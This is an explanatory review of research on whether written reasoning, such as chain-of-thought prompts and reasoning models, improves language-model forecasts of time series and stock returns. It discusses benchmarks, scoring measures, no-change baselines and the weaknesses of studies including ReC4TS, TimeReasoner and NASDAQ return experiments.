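# Language models as forecasters of financial time series: does written reasoning improve the numbers?

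## How a language model produces a numerical forecast

A financial time series is a record of one quantity, such as a share price, an exchange rate or a trading volume, at successive dates. Forecasting it means stating a value, or a range of values with probabilities, for a future date. Statisticians have long done this with models whose inputs and outputs are numbers. A large language model instead learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage. To get a forecast, the user types past prices into a prompt, and the model continues the text with predictions of future prices.

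The same model can also write an argument before it gives a number, for example by describing a trend, weighing a news item, and raising an objection. One question is whether this written reasoning lowers the forecast's error. Another is whether the number depends on the reasoning, or whether the model would have given much the same number whatever it wrote.

### From prices to tokens and back

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023) introduced LLMTime, the usual starting point for this kind of work, in *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*. They gave the language models GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 a string of past values, with no question or explanation, and had the models continue it. "Zero-shot" means that the models had no training on the series they forecast.

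The main difficulty was putting the numbers into a form the model could use. A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a chunk of text from a fixed vocabulary. Tokenisers often split numbers in awkward places. GPT-3's split 42235630 into 422, 35 and 630, and changing a single digit could produce a quite different split. Gruver and colleagues put a space between digits, so that each digit became its own token, and a comma between successive values. They dropped the decimal point, which is redundant when the number of decimals is fixed. They also scaled each series so that most values, but not all, fell below 1. The input then included some examples of a number gaining a digit, which the model could reproduce. The spaces helped GPT-3 but hurt LLaMA-2, which already split numbers into digits.

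Model families still differ in how they split numbers into tokens. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) reports single-digit tokens in Qwen and early Llama models, and tokens of one to three digits in newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models. *TOKON* (2025) shows that 1023.37 can become four tokens: 102, 3, a decimal point, and 37. To forecast that price, a model must then make four predictions in a row. An error of one in the first token changes the price by 10, while an error of one in the last changes it by 0.01, but the tokens themselves don't indicate this difference. *Speaking Numbers to LLMs* (2026) identifies this numeric interface as a key bottleneck and reports lower forecast errors when representations that carry magnitude replace the standard number tokens.

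A language model forecasts a price by assigning a probability to every possible next token. Suppose a share closes at 100, 102, 101, 103 and 102 on five successive days, and the model predicts the sixth close digit by digit. If it gives a probability of 0.95 to an opening 1, then 0.9 to a 0, then 0.3 to a 2, the forecast 102 has probability 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.3, or about 0.26. Other strings of digits share the rest. The model therefore produces a probability distribution over prices, which can take almost any shape. It can have two peaks, for instance, if a takeover bid will either succeed or collapse.

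Many commercial services hide these probabilities, but a user can roughly recover the distribution by asking the same question many times. Gruver and colleagues sampled 20 continuations, used the median at each date as the forecast, and used the spread to estimate a range. Self-consistency, a technique for chain-of-thought prompts, combines several sampled answers in a similar way. Their method, LLMTime, had the lowest or second-lowest average absolute error against purpose-built forecasting models on three collections of benchmark series, including series on air passengers and Australian wine. GPT-4 did worse than the older GPT-3, which Gruver and colleagues attributed to GPT-4's tokeniser and, probably, to the training on human ratings that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant. The chat versions of LLaMA-2 also tended to forecast worse than the raw ones.

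### One price series, four kinds of prompt

The invented share can go to a model in at least four ways. The replies below are invented too.

With **direct output**, the user lists the five closes and asks for the sixth as a bare number. The model answers 102.5.

With a **chain-of-thought prompt**, the user asks the model to write out its steps before the answer. The model writes that the price has gone up 2, down 1, up 2 and down 1, predicts another rise of 2, and answers 104. GPT-3 could continue a trend or a repeating cycle, but could only sometimes combine the two. Gruver and colleagues suggested that the model had too little room to do both operations at once, and that a written chain of thought would make the task easier. Dutulescu and colleagues, however, think a longer chain of steps does not help a model that lacks a reliable internal representation of a number's size. Their evidence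 comes from arithmetic, not forecasting, so settling the disagreement requires tests on forecasts.

A **reasoning model** needs no instruction to reason in steps, because its developers trained it to produce a long internal text before it answers. Given the same five closes, it might write that the changes alternate, then that four changes are too few to make a pattern, and finally output 102.2. Many such models have an adjustable effort level. DeepSeek-Flash, for example, has settings that run from no reasoning to a maximum, so a researcher can vary the amount of reasoning without changing the question.

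With a **narrative prompt**, the user asks for a story that contains the forecast, such as a scene in which a newsreader announces on the sixth evening that the share closed at 103.5. Pham and Cunningham (2024), in *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, tried this on American inflation and unemployment, with models whose training data stopped in September 2021. Their direct prompt opened "Please predict the inflation rate and unemployment rate for each month". Their narrative prompt asked for a scene in which Jerome Powell, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, gives a speech in October 2022 and reads out the monthly figures as past facts. Two research assistants each ran every prompt 50 times, which gave a distribution of 100 answers per prompt. Like a chain of thought, a story of this kind adds text before the number, but it is a different treatment because the text need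 not contain any analysis of the number.

If the share closes at 103 on the sixth day, the direct answer and the newsreader's forecast are both off by half a point, and the forecast from the careful argument about alternation is off by a full point. One day's result is not enough to show which method is better.

### Why an accurate forecast may not follow from its reasoning

Chang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Reasoning and Agentic Systems in Time Series*, write the difference between direct and step-by-step answers as a formula. Let X be the price history, C the instruction, K any other knowledge the model can reach, and Y the forecast. Direct output draws Y from

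P(Y | X, C, K).

If the model first writes steps z₁ to zₖ, which together form the reasoning trace Z, the probability of trace and forecast together is

P(Y | Z, X, C, K) × P(z₁ | X, C, K) × P(z₂ | z₁, X, C, K) × … × P(zₖ | z₁, …, zₖ₋₁, X, C, K).

The first factor conditions the forecast on both the trace, Z, and the original prices, X, which remain in the model's input. The formula doesn't require the model to use Z, so the model could write three paragraphs on interest rates and then produce the same number it would have produced without them.

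Faithfulness is the degree to which the stated reasoning reflects what produced the forecast, and either faithfulness or accuracy can occur without the other. The answer of 104 above follows directly from the stated pattern but is wrong. A model that argues for a fall and then writes 103 would be right, but for reasons missing from its text. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that a coherent trace does not ensure faithful reasoning, and that the mismatch is especially hard to notice in forecasting because nobody knows the right answer when the model makes its forecast.

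In the LLMTime experiments, Gruver and colleagues showed GPT-4 the code for several artificial series, gave it the values of one, and asked which function had produced them. With a chain-of-thought prompt, it did much better than chance, but it picked up the patterns better when it simply continued the numbers. They concluded that the model's numerical understanding was not fully connected to its textual understanding. The result is only suggestive, since GPT-4 was an early model and the data were artificial, but it is the reason to test a model's written reasoning and its forecast separately.

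### Text, reasoning and model: three changes that get mixed up

Researchers have to rule out two other explanations before they credit reasoning with a better forecast. The first is extra information. If a model receives news articles along with prices and then writes a paragraph about them, an improvement may come from the articles. The second is a difference between the models being compared. A reasoning model usually differs from an ordinary chat model in its training, and sometimes in its size, its tokeniser and the date its training data ends. The GPT-4 result shows how much such differences can matter even when the prompt doesn't ask for reasoning.

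Researchers often change several of these at once. LLMTime beat PromptCast, an earlier method that asks for the forecast in ordinary English ("What will the values for the next 5 time steps be?"). But PromptCast also lacked LLMTime's digit spacing and rescaling, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the English question. Pham and Cunningham's two prompts differ in the months they cover as well as in the story, since the direct one runs to June 2022 and the speech to August. Xu and colleagues find studies across the field that change the encoding of numbers, the prompt and the model together.

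In *The Price of Thought*, Chen and Wang (2026) use a cleaner design that separates the effect of news from the effect of reasoning about it. They vary only the reasoning effort within one model, and keep the prompt, stocks, output format and trading rules fixed. They repeat the comparison with three kinds of input: numbers alone, news that names the companies, and news with the names and other identifying details removed. Removing these details makes it harder for the model to recognise an event and recall what the share price did next, which is one form of look-ahead bias.

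Readers easily confuse a fourth comparison with these. In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) took three popular forecasting systems that contain a language model and either removed it or replaced it with a single small layer. Over 13 datasets and two error measures, at least one stripped-down version beat the original in 26 of 26 cases for Time-LLM, 22 for CALF and 19 for OneFitsAll. This count is a little harsh on the originals, since each had to beat three stripped-down versions at once, but the other tests point the same way. Shuffling the order of the past values on one electricity dataset raised Time-LLM's error by 52%, and by 56% with the language model removed, so the language model was not adding any special ability to use their order.

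These systems turn stretches of the series into vectors, pass the vectors through the layers of a language model, and convert the output into numbers with a final linear layer, without generating any text. Removing the language model takes millions or billions of weights out of a numerical network, while removing written reasoning leaves every weight in place and takes out only the text between question and answer. A language model could therefore be useless as a layer in such a network and still forecast better when it reasons in writing about a profit warning. Tan and colleagues themselves named reasoning about time series as a promising direction.

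Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026) also challenged the ablations directly in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*. They trained on many datasets at once, with 8 billion observations in all. In their better design, the version with a pretrained language model had the lowest error on 6 of 10 datasets from familiar sources and on 6 of 7 from sources absent from training. The 2024 result therefore probably holds for systems that learn from one small dataset at a time, and less well for others. A commentary on the trade site Risk.net, *Why know-it-all LLMs make second-rate forecasters*, nevertheless cites that result against models of the GPT-5 class, although Tan and colleagues had tested GPT-2 and an early LLaMA, with no written output. Its other evidence comes from Alexander Denev of the inflation forecaster Turnleaf Analytics, who found "very large" errors from language models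 in the firm's own tests, but the commentary gives no figures.

### How to score a forecast

**Mean squared error (MSE)** is the average of the squared gaps between forecast and outcome. If a model forecasts 102.5 and 104 for two days on which the share closes at 103, the gaps are 0.5 and 1, their squares are 0.25 and 1, and the MSE is 0.625. Squaring makes the one-point miss count four times as much as the half-point miss. Many studies report the square root (RMSE, here 0.79), which is in the same units as the price, or the average size of the gaps (mean absolute error, here 0.75).

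**The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS)** measures how closely a whole forecast distribution matches the outcome. For example, three samples from a model might be 101, 102 and 104 when the close is 103. At each price, the CRPS compares the share of samples at or below that price with the ideal share, which is 0 below 103 and 1 above it. The share is 1/3 between 101 and 102 and 2/3 between 102 and 103, and it should be 0 in both intervals. Between 103 and 104 it is still 2/3, and it should be 1. The CRPS is the sum of the squared gaps, each multiplied by the width of its interval, which is 1/9 + 4/9 + 1/9, or about 0.67. A forecast of 102 with no spread would score 1, the same as its absolute error. The distribution gets a lower, better score because it gave some probability to a higher price.

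**The Brier score** is a similar measure for yes-or-no events. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. A model that gives a 70% chance of a rise scores 0.09 if the share rises and 0.49 if it does not. If the share rises on one day but not the next, a model that says 70% both times averages 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by saying 50% every day.

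For all three of these measures, lower is better. For the next two, higher is better.

**Directional accuracy** is the percentage of forecasts that get the sign of the move right. It is meaningful only when compared with a baseline. If a stock rises on 6 days out of 10, a forecaster who always says "up" scores 60%. This matters especially for language models, because *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) reports that leading models predict gains far more often than gains occur. The choice of target can also make a model look better than it is. In *Price predictability in limit order book with deep learning model* (2024), a neural network reached 65.9% accuracy on very short-term price moves, while a rule that repeated the last value reached 64.8%. The moves were measured over overlapping periods, so each one contained most of the one before.

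**The information coefficient** suits an investor who chooses among stocks. It is the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of their returns on one date. Suppose a model ranks four stocks 1, 2, 3, 4 and their returns rank 2, 1, 4, 3. Each rank is off by one, so the squared differences add up to 4. The standard formula for rank correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1)), which with n = 4 gives 1 − 24/60, or 0.6. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores 0 on average. The coefficient depends only on the rankings, so a model can overstate every return tenfold and still score 1.

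### Why "no change" is hard to beat

A return is the percentage change in price from one date to the next. If the example share goes from 102 to 103, its return is 0.98%, or 98 basis points (a basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point). Daily returns are hard to predict because traders act on predictions. If traders knew today that a share would be worth more tomorrow, they would bid up its price today, leaving no gain for tomorrow. In the extreme case, the price follows a random walk, in which past moves carry no information about the next one. *The Role of Deep Learning in Financial Asset Management* (2025) concludes that today's price should therefore be the main baseline for any forecast of tomorrow's.

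Economists have found lasting patterns in market returns, such as the tendency of recent winners to keep outperforming for a while, but they still disagree about how much of this anyone can use in advance. The predictable part is small compared with the noise. Suppose returns typically swing by 1% a day and the part that anyone could foresee swings by 0.05%. A forecaster who knew that part perfectly would cut the mean squared error by 0.05² / 1², or 0.25%. A gain that small could be worth money, but it would be very hard to detect in a year of data.

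Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, tested the no-change forecast, which predicts that tomorrow's close will equal today's, on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Over 966 trading days from September 2021 to July 2025, it had an RMSE of 53.16 index points, an average error of 0.817% of the index, and a correlation of 0.9973 with the actual closes. The best of five linear models had an RMSE of 54.63, and the best neural network averaged 53.97. Formal tests found no significant difference between the no-change forecast and averaged forecasts from the two best networks. The same benchmark applies to language models, though the study did not test any.

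The rule that achieves an error below 1% and a correlation above 0.99 here never predicts any movement, so these figures don't by themselves show skill. The error in a next-day price forecast is today's price times the error in the forecast return. Since daily returns are mostly small, a forecast near today's price will usually be close to tomorrow's.

If the invented share closes at 100, 102, 101, 103, 102 and 103, the no-change rule misses by 2, 1, 2, 1 and 1, an average of 1.4. A forecaster who each day predicts a move of 0.1 from the last close in the wrong direction misses by an average of 1.5. That is still only about 1.5% of the price, but the directional accuracy is zero. On a chart, the forecasts would stay close to the actual prices.

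To show that reasoning improves price forecasts, a study must either compare them with a no-change forecast on the same dates or score them on returns. Under squared error, the best forecast of a noisy return is its expected value, which is nearly always smaller in size than the actual move. A forecaster who knows little should therefore predict small moves, although *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* counts it as a weakness that leading models predict moves much smaller than those that follow. A model that predicts a large move after reasoning needs a good record to justify the prediction.

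## Switching reasoning on and off for general time series

The simplest way to test written reasoning is to have a model forecast the same series with and without it, changing nothing else. Researchers have mostly done this on general collections of time series, which include data such as unemployment, petrol prices and air quality. Many of these series are easier to predict than daily share returns, so any effect of reasoning should be easier to detect.

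### ReC4TS: three pairs of models on eight series

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating System 1 vs. 2 Reasoning Approaches for Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting*, built a benchmark called ReC4TS from eight series: the retail price of chicken, drought level, the international trade balance, petrol prices, flu cases, disaster grants, unemployment and travel volume. They tested one chat model and one reasoning model from each company. They gave each model the last 96 values and asked it to forecast the next three or six months, with or without dated news summaries, which makes four settings. All the outcomes fell after October 2023, which they give as the end of the models' training data.

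The study compared a plain request for a forecast with several alternatives. The chain-of-thought prompt added an instruction to analyse historical trends and identify patterns before predicting. Self-consistency sent the plain request three times and combined the answers. The table shows the number of series, out of eight, on which each alternative had a lower MSE than the plain request to the chat model.

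| Alternative to the plain request | 3 months | 3 months, with text | 6 months | 6 months, with text | Total of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, chain-of-thought prompt | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| GPT-4o, self-consistency | 5 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 21 |
| o1-mini (reasoning model) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, chain-of-thought prompt | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, self-consistency | 4 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 21 |
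| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning model) | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3, chain-of-thought prompt | 4 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3, self-consistency | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 5 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 18 |

Asking GPT-4o to reason in steps usually made its forecasts worse, and switching to o1-mini made them worse still. Liu and colleagues concluded that reasoning strategies help more when the model also has text to read. Chain-of-thought prompts did help Gemini more often with text (12 wins of 16, compared with 6 without), but they helped DeepSeek less often (5 wins with text, 11 without).

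DeepSeek-R1 was the only reasoning model to win more often than it lost. Liu and colleagues credit its training method, which rewards final answers without grading the steps. One model is weak evidence for that, and R1 was also compared with a weaker baseline. It would have had a lower error than GPT-4o's plain forecasts in only 13 of the 32 comparisons.

The trade balance, which the benchmark labels "Economy", is the closest of the eight to a macroeconomic forecast that an investor might use. These are the MSEs for the OpenAI pair, with the standard deviation over three runs:

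| Setting | GPT-4o, plain | Chain-of-thought prompt | Self-consistency | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.631 ± 0.135 | 0.638 ± 0.410 | 0.450 ± 0.171 | 0.583 ± 0.001 |
| 3 months, with text | 0.569 ± 0.162 | 0.940 ± 0.445 | 0.291 ± 0.127 | 0.583 ± 0.001 |
| 6 months | 0.463 ± 0.146 | 1.040 ± 0.482 | 0.620 ± 0.116 | 0.359 ± 0.001 |
| 6 months, with text | 0.487 ± 0.237 | 1.027 ± 0.321 | 0.500 ± 0.184 | 0.827 ± 0.662 |

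The chain-of-thought prompt never helped GPT-4o here, and it roughly doubled the error at six months. Gemini 2.0 Flash had an error of only 0.092 at six months with the plain request, so the model mattered more than the prompt.

### Why the counts are fragile

Each score rests on very little data. The monthly series end in April 2024, so only one six-month window fits after October 2023. The three runs repeat the same question and therefore show how much the model's answers vary, but not how well it would forecast another half-year. That variation is large. For example, GPT-4o's plain forecasts of travel volume at three months had an MSE of 0.385 ± 0.471.

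Some of the scores also seem to come from failed answers. In the table above, o1-mini has an error of 0.583 at three months and 0.359 at six, both with a spread of 0.001. DeepSeek-R1 has the same two scores on the same series without text. Two models from different companies, both sampled with some randomness, should not agree to three decimals. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking has a spread of 0.001 in 15 of its 32 scores, and other models share several of those values. Perhaps the software substituted a default forecast when it could not read an answer, although Liu and colleagues do not discuss the repeats. All three wins by reasoning models on the trade balance are scores of this kind.

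A failed answer may have decided other comparisons too. GPT-4o's error on the three-month chicken price forecast was 0.909 ± 1.275 with the chain-of-thought prompt and 0.021 with the plain request. The chain-of-thought mean and spread fit two runs with errors near 0.008 and one at 2.712. DeepSeek-R1's score on the same series with text is also 2.712, again with almost no spread. Chain-of-thought prompting therefore probably beat the plain request in two of GPT-4o's three runs, although the series counts as a loss for reasoning.

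A more basic problem with the comparison is that the plain request includes no instruction to leave out reasoning. In Liu and colleagues' sample answers to it, GPT-4o reviews past winters and discusses trends before giving its numbers. In one, it lists chicken prices that fell from November to December in both 2015 and 2022, says that recent years show prices rising into December, and forecasts a rise. For the chat models, then, the benchmark measures the effect of adding an instruction to reason when the model often writes out its reasoning anyway, rather than the difference between reasoning and direct output.

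### Why self-consistency did better

Self-consistency won 62 of 96 comparisons across the three chat models, compared with 44 for chain-of-thought prompts and 31 for reasoning models. Liu and colleagues suggest that it selects the most coherent reasoning path. But their code only combines the three numbers and doesn't compare reasoning paths. Combining numbers can lower the error even if the model's reasoning is no better.

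To see why, let m be the best forecast anyone could make from the information in the prompt. The outcome is m + ε, where ε is noise with mean 0 and variance σ². A single answer from the model is m + b + e. Here b is the bias, the amount by which the model's answers to this question are off on average, and e is the random variation from one answer to the next, with mean 0 and variance V. If the model gives n independent answers, their average misses the outcome by b + ē − ε, where ē is the average of the n values of e. The variance of ē is V/n. When the miss is squared and averaged, the cross terms vanish, because ē and ε are independent and both have mean 0. What remains is

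expected squared error = σ² + b² + V/n.

Suppose a share price has noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a model's answers have a bias of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2. One answer has an expected squared error of 1 + 0.25 + 1.44 = 2.69. The average of three answers has an error of 1 + 0.25 + 0.48 = 1.73, which is 36% lower. With twenty answers the error is 1.32, and averaging more answers cannot bring it below 1.25. Reasoning that removed all the bias from a single answer would reduce its error by only 9%, to 2.44.

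The formula applies to averages, and it is not entirely clear that ReC4TS uses one. According to the paper's text, it takes the median of the three answers, but the printed code calls a function named "average_predictions". With a median, the sampling term for three normally distributed answers is about 0.45V instead of 0.33V, and the error in the example would be 1.90. The results suggest averaging, because some errors are very large, and a single extreme answer would badly distort an average of three but not a median. GPT-4o's self-consistency error on petrol prices, at six months with text, was 33.7, against 0.365 for the plain request, and DeepSeek-V3 had an error of 94.3 on travel volume.

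Under the formula, averaging should have a lower expected error than a single answer on every series where answers vary, but it won only about two-thirds of the comparisons. A few of the others were ties, and most of the rest probably reflect the small number of runs and occasional extreme answers. Win counts are therefore noisy, and 10 wins of 32 or 18 of 32 are weak evidence about the effect of reasoning.

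To separate the effect of averaging from that of reasoning, Liu and colleagues also drew different numbers of samples from Chronos and Moirai, two forecasting models that write no text, and took the median. On daily exchange rates, Moirai's MSE fell from 0.00380 with one sample to 0.00136 with five and 0.00111 with forty. Using more than forty made almost no difference. A fair test should therefore use the same number of samples with reasoning as without it.

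Reasoning can change the bias and the variation at the same time. GPT-4o's errors on the trade balance varied 1.4 to 3.3 times as much from run to run with the chain-of-thought prompt as without it. In *LLM Flow Processes for Text-Conditioned Regression* (2026), reasoning instead reduced the variation between a model's samples of one periodic series. The samples differed usefully without reasoning but all followed a single template with it. On another series, which changed abruptly partway through, the model detected the change only when it reasoned. If all the samples share a mistaken pattern, averaging can't remove the mistake, so it is part of the bias.

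### One model, with and without a reasoning step

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM as Forecasting Planner*, ran a cleaner comparison as a baseline for a method of their own. Their direct prompt told the model to return only the forecast. The other prompt was identical except that it asked for brief reasoning first. They tested four small open models on the collection of series that ReC4TS also draws on, with about 50 windows for each series and horizon, and repeated everything with three random seeds. These are the MSEs for two of the series:

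| Model | Trade balance, direct | Trade balance, reasoning | Unemployment, direct | Unemployment, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.048 | 0.070 | 2.422 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.035 | 0.059 | 1.052 | 0.720 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.059 | 0.103 | 2.423 | 0.765 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.039 | 0.105 | 0.803 | 0.708 |

With reasoning, all four models forecast unemployment better but the trade balance worse. The text supplied with both series included figures that indicated their scale, so missing numerical information does not explain the difference. The test months run up to 2024 and may overlap with the models' training data, so some of the gain on unemployment could come from recall.

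Reasoning also produced some very large errors. Qwen2.5-7B's error on petrol prices rose from 1.0 to 33.3. The flu series is a percentage between 0 and 8, but Llama-3.1-8B wrote forecasts that looked like patient counts. Nguyen and colleagues found that the extreme failures came mainly from wrong units or scale, and that the predicted trends were often reasonable.

On Context-is-Key, a set of tasks in which the text contains information that the past numbers lack, reasoning lowered the error of all four models. Qwen2.5-7B's error, measured by a variant of the CRPS, fell from 0.267 to 0.220, the best result of any method tested. But reasoning can also make a model more vulnerable to irrelevant text. When Nguyen and colleagues mixed in real but irrelevant sentences from other tasks, the error rose by about 20% with the direct prompt and 29% with reasoning.

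### Context without reasoning prompts

Yang (2025), in *Context information can be more important than reasoning for time series forecasting*, tested seven prompts on GPT-4o-mini. The baseline used the PromptCast format, which puts the question in ordinary English, and gave the dates, the units and what the numbers measured. The others added some form of reasoning. One included a worked example, another told the model to make a plan and carry it out, and a third had it split the series into trend, season and short-term variation.

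Each series in the first three datasets had 15 daily values, and the model had to predict the next one. The table gives the root mean squared error for four of the prompts.

| Prompt | Visitors to a place | City temperature | Electricity use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline with context | 9.67 | 8.05 | 650 |
| "Think step by step" | 10.34 | 8.47 | 717 |
| Step by step, with a worked example | 10.77 | 7.36 | 612 |
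| Trend and season, with a worked example | 17.01 | 17.83 | 3,641 |

The simple instruction to think step by step did worse than the baseline on all three datasets. A worked example helped on two of them, but Yang adapted the example from the best of a few responses to the same datasets, which gave that prompt a small advantage.

The fourth dataset contained 96 hourly values of a household's electric current, and the task was to predict the next six. A prompt that separates short-term from long-term forecasting had the lowest error for the first hour, at 3.81 against 4.25 for the baseline. By the sixth hour its error had grown to 6.23, while the baseline's was 4.70.

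Yang read the answers and found errors that help explain the bad results. GPT-4o-mini often made mistakes in sums with many terms. When it split a series into parts, it often did not subtract the trend before estimating the season, so it counted the trend more than once and produced forecasts two or three times too high. In many cases it also abandoned its stated plan and relied on the last few values. Each additional written step could introduce an error that carried through to the forecast.

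The results do not quite support the paper's title. Every prompt included the context, so Yang could not measure how much the context contributed. The experiment shows that reasoning prompts added little when the context was already provided.

Other studies have compared forecasts with and without context, with mixed results. In *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (2025), adding context cut the error of one small Llama model from 0.832 to 0.281, but the error of an even smaller one fell only from 0.357 to 0.336. In *Language Models Still Struggle to Zero-shot Reason about Time Series* (2024), Merrill, Tan and colleagues gave GPT-4 descriptions of what would happen later in artificial series, but its forecasts hardly improved. The benefit of context, like that of reasoning, seems to depend on the model and the task.

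### Newer models

Results are also mixed for newer models than GPT-4o and o1-mini. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) compared three reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on periods after January 2025. GPT-5 forecast better than GPT-4o, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 did significantly worse than their counterparts. Across models, forecasting accuracy correlated with factual knowledge and the ability to use long inputs, but not with scores in mathematics and science, the subjects that developers of reasoning models emphasise.

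*TFRBench* (2026), a benchmark that scores both reasoning and forecasts, also reports that chain-of-thought reasoning helps in some cases but not others. Requiring Gemini 3 Pro to write out its reasoning cut its error by about 20%, from 1.037 to 0.834, on a scale where 1 roughly matches a simple forecast that repeats past values. Because a recent model improved this much, GPT-4o's failures do not establish a general limit.

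### TimeReasoner: a reasoning model against trained forecasters

*Can Slow-thinking LLMs Reason Over Time?* (Wang, Cheng and Liu, 2025) reports some of the best results for a reasoning model. Its system, TimeReasoner, prompts DeepSeek-R1, without further training, to forecast a series from its past values, their dates and a description of the data. On most datasets, the model received 96 values and predicted the next 96. The paper compares it mainly with neural networks trained on earlier parts of the same series.

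TimeReasoner had the lowest MSE on five of ten datasets. Its error was lower than the next-best method's by 22% and 10% at two air-quality stations, by 20% and 11% on two hourly electricity datasets, and by a small margin on wind data. On the two electricity datasets with readings every 15 minutes, several of the trained networks had lower error than TimeReasoner.

The financial results were much less impressive. On daily exchange rates, TimeReasoner's MSE was 0.0009, the same as three competitors. On NASDAQ stock data it was 0.0008, against 0.0007 for the best methods, one of which is a simple linear model. The comparison did not include a forecast of "no change", so even the tie on exchange rates does not show that the model could predict their movements.

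These results don't isolate the effect of reasoning. TimeReasoner beat LLMTime, which continues a string of numbers without reasoning, on all ten datasets, but the two also differ in their prompts and in how they present the data. Removing the dates from the prompt more than doubled the error on NASDAQ, from 0.0008 to 0.0021. To isolate the effect of reasoning, Wang and colleagues would have had to give the same model the same information with its reasoning turned off.

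They did compare different ways of organising the reasoning within DeepSeek-R1. For forecasts of 48 or 96 steps, the best method was to predict one part, feed it back to the model and predict the next. For 144 or 192 steps, errors built up from one part to the next, and having the model pause and reflect within a single answer worked better.

### Do longer reasoning traces give better forecasts?

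Wang and colleagues also claim that deeper reasoning leads to lower error, measuring depth by the number of tokens in the reasoning trace. They ran the model three times on each sample, ranked the runs by length and by error, and found that the run with the longest trace was more often the most accurate. Comparing runs on the same sample is sensible because differences in difficulty between samples then don't affect the comparison.

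Three runs per sample are still very few. If length made no difference, the longest trace would be the most accurate a third of the time, and Wang and colleagues report no test of whether their results differ from that by more than chance. The length of each trace was also determined by the model. A trace might be short because the model skipped part of the task or made an early mistake, and the same lapse might have caused the forecast error. In that case, forcing the model to write more would not necessarily help.

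TimeReasoner found an association between reasoning length and accuracy in one model. A stronger test would have the experimenter set the amount of reasoning, as Chen and Wang do for stock rankings, or change the content of the reasoning trace, as *Time Series Forecasting via Reasoning* (2025) does for a model trained to reason.

### Trading volume

The NASDAQ dataset contains five daily series: the opening, closing, highest and lowest prices, and the trading volume. Volume can remain predictable in a way that returns cannot, because traders who expect a busy day tomorrow have no reason to make trades today that would remove the pattern.

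Wang and colleagues do not report a separate result for trading volume. Their score averages the error over all five series, which could hide a large difference between volume and prices. For example, errors of 0.0003 on each of the four price series and 0.0028 on volume would average 0.0008, and so would errors of 0.0008 on all five. This average therefore cannot show whether DeepSeek-R1 forecasts volume well or whether its reasoning helps, and there appears to be almost no other published evidence on reasoning and trading volume.

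## Switching reasoning on and off for stock returns

Stock returns are harder to predict than petrol prices or unemployment, so it takes far more data to tell whether reasoning improves the forecasts. An early test reported a gain. Later tests with better controls found no reliable gain, but they were too small to rule out a useful one.

### An early gain on NASDAQ stocks

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal Data Meets LLM*, had GPT-4 forecast weekly and monthly returns for NASDAQ-100 companies from June 2022 to June 2023. The prompt gave a company profile, weekly news summaries, past returns and examples from three similar companies. For weekly forecasts, GPT-4 chose one of 12 bins, from D5+ (a fall of more than 5%) to U5+ (a rise of more than 5%). For the reasoning version, Yu and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt: "Can you reason step by step before finalizing the output?"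 They ran the same comparison on Open LLaMA, a smaller model they had first trained on forecasts from earlier years.

| Model and horizon | Direction correct, without → with reasoning | Exact bin correct | MSE, in bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, weekly | 65.8% → 66.5% | 32.7% → 35.2% | 20.6 → 18.7 |
| GPT-4, monthly | 65.3% → 69.5% | 26.5% → 28.6% | 58.2 → 50.4 |
| Open LLaMA, weekly | 62.2% → 64.7% | 26.5% → 30.7% | 23.3 → 21.0 |
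| Open LLaMA, monthly | 60.1% → 62.2% | 22.6% → 24.4% | 63.3 → 63.5 |

Reasoning improved 11 of the 12 scores. With it, GPT-4 predicted the direction correctly in about 36 more of roughly 5,200 weekly forecasts, a small gain of 0.7 percentage points, and in about 55 more of 1,300 monthly forecasts, a gain of 4.2 points. Shares in the index tend to rise and fall together, so 13 months of returns provide much less evidence than 1,300 independent forecasts would. Yu and colleagues give no margins of error.

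Even without the extra sentence, GPT-4 wrote a summary and keywords for the coming week's news before it gave the return, so the comparison, as in ReC4TS, isn't between reasoning and direct output.

In one example, GPT-4 forecast a rise of up to 1% for Apple without the extra sentence and a rise of 1% to 2% with it. Apple rose by 2% to 3%. The reasoning trace listed several recent weeks of gains as a positive factor. This argument is risky because stock returns tend to reverse slightly over short periods. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that language models put too much weight on recent performance, and that this error was hard to remove by changing the prompt.

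Some of the accuracy of both versions may come from look-ahead bias. Yu and colleagues used the index's members on 1 June 2023, near the end of the test year, so they left out companies that had already dropped out after doing badly. If the extra sentence made GPT-4 more optimistic, leaving out those companies would also make it look more accurate.

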